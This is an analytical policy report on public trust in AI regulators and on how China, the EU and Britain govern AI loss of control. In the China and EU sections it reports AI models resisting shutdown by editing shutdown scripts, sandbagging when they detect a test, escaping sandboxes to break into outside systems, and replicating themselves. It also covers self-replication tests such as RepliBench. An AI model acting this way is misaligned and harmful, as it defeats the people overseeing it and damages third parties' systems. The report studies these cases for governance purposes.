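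The wording of a question also affects how much trust people report. A later Pew survey of 5,119 Americans, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 67% didn't trust the government to regulate AI, 20 points more than the share who didn't trust "the U.S." in 2025. Trust may have fallen, but "the government" probably also makes people think of politicians, while "the U.S." can include courts, universities and companies.

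In the later survey, 59% of Americans distrusted companies, and even more distrusted the government. Yet in the conjoint experiment, Americans preferred government rules to rules written by technology firms. Both results make sense if people doubt the government's competence but still don't want companies to regulate themselves. Low trust in government is therefore weak evidence that Americans want less regulation.

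### Where China now leads

Pew asked about trust in regulators again in 2026, in its survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the European Union. This time China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

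The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the result under a broader headline, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). It said people trusted China more than the US or the EU in a Pew survey of 12 countries and regions. Those 12 are about a third of the places where Pew conducted interviews that year, so the finding doesn't describe world opinion.

The median share of people who trusted China to regulate AI was 27% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, but these figures can't show a trend because they come from different sets of countries. None of the five places where China led in 2026 was in the 2025 survey. In 2025, more people already trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but that year's median also included Japan, where 7% trusted China, and many European countries where most people distrusted it. China would probably have scored higher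 in 2025 too if the survey had covered only middle-income countries.

Opinion may also have changed. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year. A commentary in Asia Times attributes China's lead in general popularity mostly to worsening views of the United States. In Canada, the share who considered the United States reliable fell by 48 points, while the share who considered China reliable rose by 30. If people's trust in a country to regulate AI depends on how much they like that country, China could have gained on the United States even if people learned nothing more about Chinese AI rules.

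Europe shows less sign of such a change. Asia Times reports that Xi Jinping's highest rating in any European country was 37%, in the United Kingdom. The Next Web reports that China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust as a supplier of AI in Public First's survey of 15 countries.

### Leading the race or slowing it down

Americans who want AI regulated may also want their country to stay ahead in developing it, and these goals can conflict. *What Americans think about the global AI race* draws on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

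| Group | Extremely or very important (%) | Somewhat important (%) | Not too or not at all important (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43 | 34 | 22 |
| Aged 18–29 | 26 | 37 | 36 |
| Aged 30–49 | 37 | 35 | 25 |
| Aged 50–64 | 51 | 33 | 16 |
| Aged 65 and over | 56 | 30 | 11 |
| Republicans and leaners | 54 | 32 | 14 |
| Democrats and leaners | 34 | 35 | 29 |

A newspaper could accurately report from these answers either that 77% of Americans consider American leadership at least somewhat important or that 56% consider it somewhat important at most.

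Opinion differs more by age than by party. Adults under 30, whose concern about AI has grown fastest, care least about whether the United States leads in the technology. In the same survey, 55% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, and 56% thought American leadership extremely or very important, so at least 11% of them held both views.

Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the United States was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Few Americans, then, share the premise of a politician who argues against slowing down because the United States would lose its lead.

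Americans seem much keener to slow AI development when pollsters ask only about its pace. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Those who thought it was too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. But the question was about AI development in the United States and didn't mention other countries.

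The following results show how much depends on what a question includes:

| What the pollster asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing too fast, with no rival mentioned (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 64% said too fast |
| Whether to pause advanced AI until it is proved safe, with no rival mentioned (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) | 64% wanted an immediate pause |
| How important it is for the US to lead, with no danger mentioned (Pew, June 2026) | 43% said extremely or very important |
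| Whether to fall behind for the sake of safety or accept the risks to stay ahead (Public First, September 2026) | 43% would fall behind, 37% would accept the risks |

Support for caution was about 20 points lower in the question that mentioned falling behind a rival. That mention may not explain the whole difference, because the questions also came from different pollsters and offered different choices. To measure its effect, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask both halves the same question, mentioning the rival to only one.

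Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, but more respondents in the Public First poll still favoured caution. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. This doesn't show that they opposed racing China, since they may have had other reasons, including jobs and data centres.

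Americans who want a slower pace have no obvious party to support. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Supporters of the two parties agreed on keeping AI under human control but differed sharply on how much priority to give competition with other countries. An international agreement would therefore involve the AI policy issue that divides Americans most.

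### What polls leave out about a treaty

None of these American questions describes a treaty. The Public First question presents the United States as slowing down alone, while a treaty would require China to slow down too. The 43% willing to fall behind for safety would presumably also accept a deal that held both countries back. Some of the 37% who would rather accept the risks might accept it too, since they may object to falling behind rather than to slowing down. If so, support for a deal that both sides kept would probably be above 43%.

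Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively in 2025, so people might not believe that both sides were keeping a treaty. A treaty that relied on each government to supervise its own companies would face that distrust, but one with inspections might not. A conjoint experiment could test this by varying who signs, who checks compliance and how long the delay would last. It would be more informative than another question about whether rules should be "international".

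There is even less evidence on how people in China and Europe view an AI race between countries. In the conjoint experiment, Germans, Britons and Chinese people answered questions about innovation, but not about falling behind another country. Germans and Britons might support international rules less if the United States and China refused to join.

Chinese preferences could change in the other direction. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Chinese respondents had more confidence in international rules than Americans did, and most of the elite students surveyed in 2024 thought AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both views are compatible with choosing national regulation in the conjoint experiment, because a person can want the Chinese government to regulate Chinese companies and also to agree with the US government on limits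 that both countries will enforce.

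## How China's government and scientists treat loss of control

The Chinese public worries relatively little about losing control of AI, but Chinese officials have warned about it in writing since 2024, and their warnings have become more specific each year. Most of these warnings appear in speeches and guidance, while the rules that companies must obey deal mainly with the content AI produces.

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

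In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party. It was their first on AI since 2018. In the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi calls the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asks for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Only one of the six paragraphs on his speech is about risk. The others are mostly about how China can get ahead in AI, with better chips, software, data and education.

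Xi also said that AI must be "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控), but the word is ambiguous. In the same speech he asked for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity.

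Xi has also used the narrower word *shikong*, "out of control". Arcesati writes that Xi warned of *shikong* in January 2026, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. He is first known to have used the word about AI specifically that July, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asks governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (习, 2026), he adds that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve "measures to prevent loss of control" (防范失控的措施).

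Arcesati thinks Chinese leaders may not mean the same thing by human control as Western safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, defined human control broadly enough to include preserving people's judgement and power as they rely more on AI. That concern is closer to gradual loss of control than to a machine that nobody can switch off.

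### Three versions of a safety framework

The most detailed official writing on loss of control comes from TC260, a committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

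The first version already described a sudden loss of control. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, they added that AI might first make an unexpected "leap" in intelligence, and they included a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

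*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the safeguards proposed in version 2.0. TC260 recommends that developers build human control into critical stages of an AI system, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggests "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong. It also raises a concern closer to gradual loss of control, that people who rely on AI could lose some of their ability to learn, research and create independently.

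TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one. It describes models that were ordered to shut down but kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. It also describes models that detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and doesn't name the models.

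The preface also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement. TC260 writes that the question of whether the technology will develop beyond human foresight and control deserves "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

Version 3.0 partly answers Arcesati's doubt by showing that at least the experts who draft China's standards worry about AI that disobeys. In July, Xi had distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati took as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. Two months later, TC260 listed deceiving testers, disobeying users and insufficient alignment as inherent risks. Insufficient alignment means that training fails to make a model absorb its safety rules.

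Version 3.0's section on preventing loss of control repeats, word for word, a long passage from Xi's speech, including the demand that AI always remain under human control. A leader's words can spread quickly through the bureaucracy, so the same wording in several Chinese documents may reflect one decision at the top rather than several independent judgements.

The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it doesn't break the law. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and standards for labelling AI content took effect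 within the following year. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

### What companies must do

The table compares the main Chinese documents by their legal force and by how far they deal with loss of control.

| Document | Legal force | Whom it addresses | What it asks for | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (August 2023) | Binding | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Security assessment and registration | Hardly covered |
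| National emergency plan (revised February 2025) | Binding on officials | Government departments | Preparation for emergencies, including AI incidents | Could fall under AI incidents |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | None | Governments and other organisations worldwide | Risk assessment, shared information on threats, emergency response | Covered by general language on risk |
| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Binding | AI services and online platforms | Visible and hidden labels on AI content | Not covered |
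| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Binding | Mainly the state, in its article on AI | Support for AI research, risk monitoring and safety supervision | Covered by general language on risk |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | Developers and providers of agents | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Named directly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Developers, providers, users and regulators | Risk grading, technical safeguards and human control | Named directly |

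The documents that explicitly mention loss of control have the least legal force. The binding documents either concern content or give the government a general duty to monitor risks.

Under the Interim Measures, a company must assess the security of its service and register it with the CAC before release if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The test standard that TC260 wrote for these assessments lists 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but it does not list a model resisting being switched off.

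To apply the standard, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A chatbot that is able to copy itself to another computer could still pass by giving acceptable answers.

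The assessment also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. It takes place before public release, and the Interim Measures don't apply to models that a company only develops or uses internally, but a model could escape while it is still being developed. According to The Straits Times, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026.

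The labelling rules require services to visibly mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and to put a hidden mark in the file's data. They make it easier to detect fraud and fake news, but don't help anyone stop an AI system. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned several apps for breaking the rules, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI.

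The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to a practical policy on loss of control. The CAC and other agencies name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and ask developers to improve their ability to discover, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour. They also want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. An agent that can complete a hundred steps in a minute will be much less useful if a person has to approve each one, so the effect of the guidelines depends largely on which decisions developers consider important enough to need approval.

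Courts may give companies another reason to keep agents under control. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion by the Supreme People's Court on who must pay when AI causes harm. For generative AI that exists only as software, victims must show that the provider was at fault; the court set a stricter standard for robots. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

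China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up research into one. The Party also called for better AI laws and ethical standards in its recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026. That passage is mainly about spreading AI through the economy.

### Scientists and safety bodies

Several leading Chinese scientists have publicly agreed with Western colleagues that AI could escape human control. In May 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Center for Long-term AI signed a one-sentence international statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in proposing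 limits on AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan also helped plan the first Singapore Consensus in 2025, an international list of priorities for safety research. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

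Joint statements show what their signatories believe, but they don't show what the Chinese government will do. The signatories are also a small group, and scientists who disagree have no reason to sign. But the same concern appears among researchers closer to policy. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, calling the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in how China governs AI. He made this argument in a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), where he listed the long-term survival of humanity among the things to protect, after national security and social stability.

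Chinese academics are now discussing superintelligence too. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Fudan University presented a report on changing risks in an age of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026). The report's advisers include scholars from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and an expert from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which drafts technical standards.

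Chinese laboratories have also tested for loss of control. In December 2024, Fudan researchers told two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, to copy themselves onto the computer they were running on. Meta's model produced a working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measured their ability to copy themselves, not their inclination to do so. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory published tests of many Chinese and Western models for dangers including self-replication and deception. It found that none had crossed its most serious warning lines, though some reasoning models had crossed the earlier ones. Both results are old by the standards of the field.

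In February 2025, several of these institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in dealings with other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with its own staff who test models. The Chinese arrangement lets the government draw on the country's best experts, but makes it harder for outsiders to see who is responsible for testing a dangerous model.

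### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a summary of its policy on extreme risks on 3 December 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it, so its developer can't recall it after release. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the company saying that research increasingly suggests the most advanced models may already be able to cause "systemic consequences". The company lists four such risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

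In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably guide a model, change it or shut it down. DeepSeek says it will test every model it plans to release openly without the protective filters of its own website, because people who download the model won't have them. For each of the four risks, it then compares the model with those already available:

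- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release it after the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the best models that companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek must analyse the risk further, apply safeguards strictly and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model equals or exceeds the best models of any kind. DeepSeek may release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

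The levels depend on what competitors have released, not on a fixed amount of danger. If another company releases a dangerous open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that is almost as capable will count as L1. Comparing models this way makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal gains little from a second model that is no better than the first. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second model that resists shutdown is an additional danger.

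The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. Liu questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has disclosed more troubling test results. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that during testing and training, MiniMax's M4 model found and combined software flaws to escape from its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences and removed some capabilities from the public version, and it will offer those capabilities only to selected Chinese research institutions. Publishing these results reveals a danger but also advertises the model's capabilities. Alibaba,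 Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly also announced restrictions, though Ma describes these as measures against misuse.

### How sincere is the concern?

The growth in official concern is hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience. It released the document during China's cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly the following week would have offered a larger international audience. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event. Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies learn from such documents what the leadership may soon require.

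The timing is also consistent with a real change in officials' views. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, but have taken it more seriously as those models have approached the frontier. Officials now also have a domestic example, because in August 2026, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

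The Party also has its own reasons to fear loss of control. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI beyond human control is also beyond the Party's control. A government that puts political security first may therefore worry a great deal about AI that disobeys, but less about people gradually handing decisions to AI that obeys the Party.

The sceptical reading starts from the priority officials give to development. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance, although it also describes reducing risk as the starting point and the aim. According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026), Xi stressed the importance of China developing AI at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric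 and practice".

Controlling information also ranks above controlling AI in the binding rules. In November 2025 Xi led another Politburo session, on managing the internet. Georgetown University researchers who translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) conclude that he sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online.

Safety language also has diplomatic uses. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms and showed its willingness to cooperate. Lu adds that China has a growing incentive to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries, because Chinese models now compete with American ones for their business. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". In his July speech, Xi also promoted China's new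 world AI organisation and offered training to developing countries.

In the same speech, just after demanding that AI remain under human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He didn't name the United States, but Chinese officials often use this phrase to criticise American limits on exports of advanced chips. For these officials, AI *anquan* can include protection from American policy. In version 3.0, TC260 lists such export controls among the security risks of AI because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

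Many people in Beijing suspect that Western warnings about loss of control are meant to hold China back. The foreign ministry made a charge of "fearmongering" in September 2026, and the state-run Global Times returned to the subject in December. Liu Wei, a researcher in Beijing, told Ma that some foreigners use the issue of security against Chinese competitors. Ma cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American companies shouldn't pause unless China joins in. But Amodei was asking for both countries to slow down together, which would hold back American companies too.

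China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, worries instead about a rival having powerful AI. The Straits Times reports that he warned in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Stronger Chinese models and better defences would address his concern, even if they made loss of control more likely.

China's government can believe both that AI might escape control and that the United States exaggerates the danger to gain an advantage, so suspicion of American motives doesn't prove that Chinese concern is insincere. The sceptical evidence mostly shows that officials give loss of control a lower priority than growth and political security, which they could do while still considering the danger real.

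### Evidence that would settle the question

What the Chinese government is willing to spend or give up would be better evidence of its concern about loss of control than further speeches, though some actions would be clearer evidence than others. New limits on open-weight models, for example, could mean that officials fear losing control of them or, as Arcesati points out, could equally mean that officials want to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

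Enforcement would be the clearest sign that China's concern about loss of control is more than diplomacy. The sanctions Mills reports were for missing labels. If the CAC delayed a profitable Chinese model because the model had resisted shutdown in a test, diplomacy alone could hardly explain the decision, especially if the CAC never announced it abroad. A rule that covered models still in development would also be stronger evidence than another check on public chatbots.

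**Published test results** would be almost as informative. Britain's institute, not a Chinese one, reported that Kimi K3 had evaded its controls. A Chinese state body would be unlikely to publish a similar finding about a leading Chinese model just to improve China's image, because the finding would embarrass a national champion and help China's foreign critics.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing of AI safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results and regulators make spot checks. If the tests covered only forbidden content, regulators could run such a system for years without learning much about loss of control.

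Evidence about **money and staff** would show whether the government means to fill that gap, such as the budget for research on keeping advanced AI under control, compared with spending on chips and new models, and the number of people testing full-time for loss of control. A permanent institute with access to unreleased models would be a stronger commitment than a network of experts who have other jobs.

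The planned standard for grading AI risks and the proposed AI law will be an early test of whether the government's concern about loss of control is sincere. Rules that require developers to prove they can shut a model down, and punish those that can't, would make the case for sincerity much stronger, while rules that only add more questions about forbidden content would support the sceptics. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted in July 2026 that the government would expand testing before release and tighten the rules on which models companies may publish.

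## How European governments and the United States treat loss of control

European Union (EU) law requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models, while China has so far included this only in guidance. Britain relies on tests that companies accept voluntarily. In the United States, the federal government has resisted regulating frontier AI, but California and New York have passed their own laws.

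### How the AI Act reaches frontier models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Examples of such risks in the Act's introductory text include models that copy themselves or train other models.

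Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, places a model in this category if technical tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or effects are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations.

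By a common rule of thumb, training FLOP is about 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵. Developers plan how much computing they will use, so they know before training starts whether the strict rules will apply.

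Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of its ability with far less computing, so the small model may stay below the threshold. The Commission can still add such a model to the category by decision, or change the threshold. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the category should follow the most advanced models of the day, which only a handful of companies then made. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that the threshold covered every frontier model at the time.

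### What a signatory of the Code must do

The Act requires these developers, in broad terms, to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, as its drafters explain in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

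CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A company therefore can't skip loss of control on the grounds that it seems far-fetched. The work runs through the whole life of a model:

1. The company writes a safety framework. It defines tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and the level of risk it will accept. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.
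2. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training.
3. Before it puts the model on the market, it carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, writes scenarios for each and tests the model. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
4. It reports what it has done to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and gives the office an uncensored copy of the framework.
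5. After release, it monitors the model. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk has become unacceptable.

For loss of control, a company might write a scenario in which a model with access to the company's servers copies itself to an outside computer. The company would then test whether the model can do this and whether it ever tries to, and use the results to assign the model to a tier.

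The developer sets the risk tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable, so a lenient developer can approve its own model. The AI Office can disagree, and Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of obeying the law. But to overrule a developer, an official needs to understand the model about as well as the developer does.

Most of the large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, as did the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

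### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not punish anyone until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents and access to models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

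The Commission named loss of control among the risks when it announced these powers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and referred to recent public concern about "AI acting outside human control". Detailed rules on how the Commission tests models and imposes fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

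The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, three days after Coxon's resignation, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Five days later, Commission President von der Leyen called for limits on the pace of development (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

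Two incidents from the summer became the first test of the law. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions to leading developers included whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement.

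It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) points out. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers laboratory accidents. But the exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one once the agent reached somebody else's computers, though the companies could answer that they never intended to test anything there.

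If the lawyers are right, the EU's binding rules, like China's, don't cover models still in development. Signatories to the Code promise to manage risks during development too, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

The AI Office also has few people for the work. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The scientific panel adds 60 outside experts, but most have jobs at universities or other organisations.

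### What the omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's laws on data and technology. It separated the part about AI and hurried it through because, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, important rules would otherwise have taken effect on 2 August 2026. The law took effect on 27 July.

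The omnibus did not weaken any protections against AI that nobody can switch off. It left the rules on general-purpose models unchanged, including those on systemic risk, as the National Law Review notes. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model, according to the CADE Project.

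The EU delayed its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI. Rules for systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The rules require companies to design each system so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it, and to guard against people's tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking.

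That duty of human oversight is the AI Act's main protection against gradual loss of control, and the EU has postponed it. A bank that lets software decide on loans, or an employer that lets it sort applicants, will have at least 16 more months before the Act requires this oversight. The EU's rules on sudden loss of control remain on schedule.

### Britain tests models but does not regulate them

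Britain left the EU before the AI Act became law. In 2024 the new Labour government promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it still has not introduced a bill. Britain's main instrument is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, which tests models with their developers' consent.

Some of AISI's tests directly concern loss of control. RepliBench, published in April 2025, breaks self-replication into smaller abilities, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own weights out of a company's servers, and staying active on a new machine. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on most groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models' success rate on self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The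 tests used simplified settings, and today's models are far more capable than those tested.

The summer's incidents and September's warnings put pressure on the British government to legislate. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as divided over how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

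In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published four days after Breese's article, the government promised to consider changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The changes would be meant to protect hospitals and utilities from risks that include "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Officials would also plan for serious incidents involving AI agents and look at how companies could report near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, but he announced no penalty for doing so.

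Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government then added a stronger measure to the same bill, with little publicity. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. AISI would no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill, though they would not have to submit every new model for testing.

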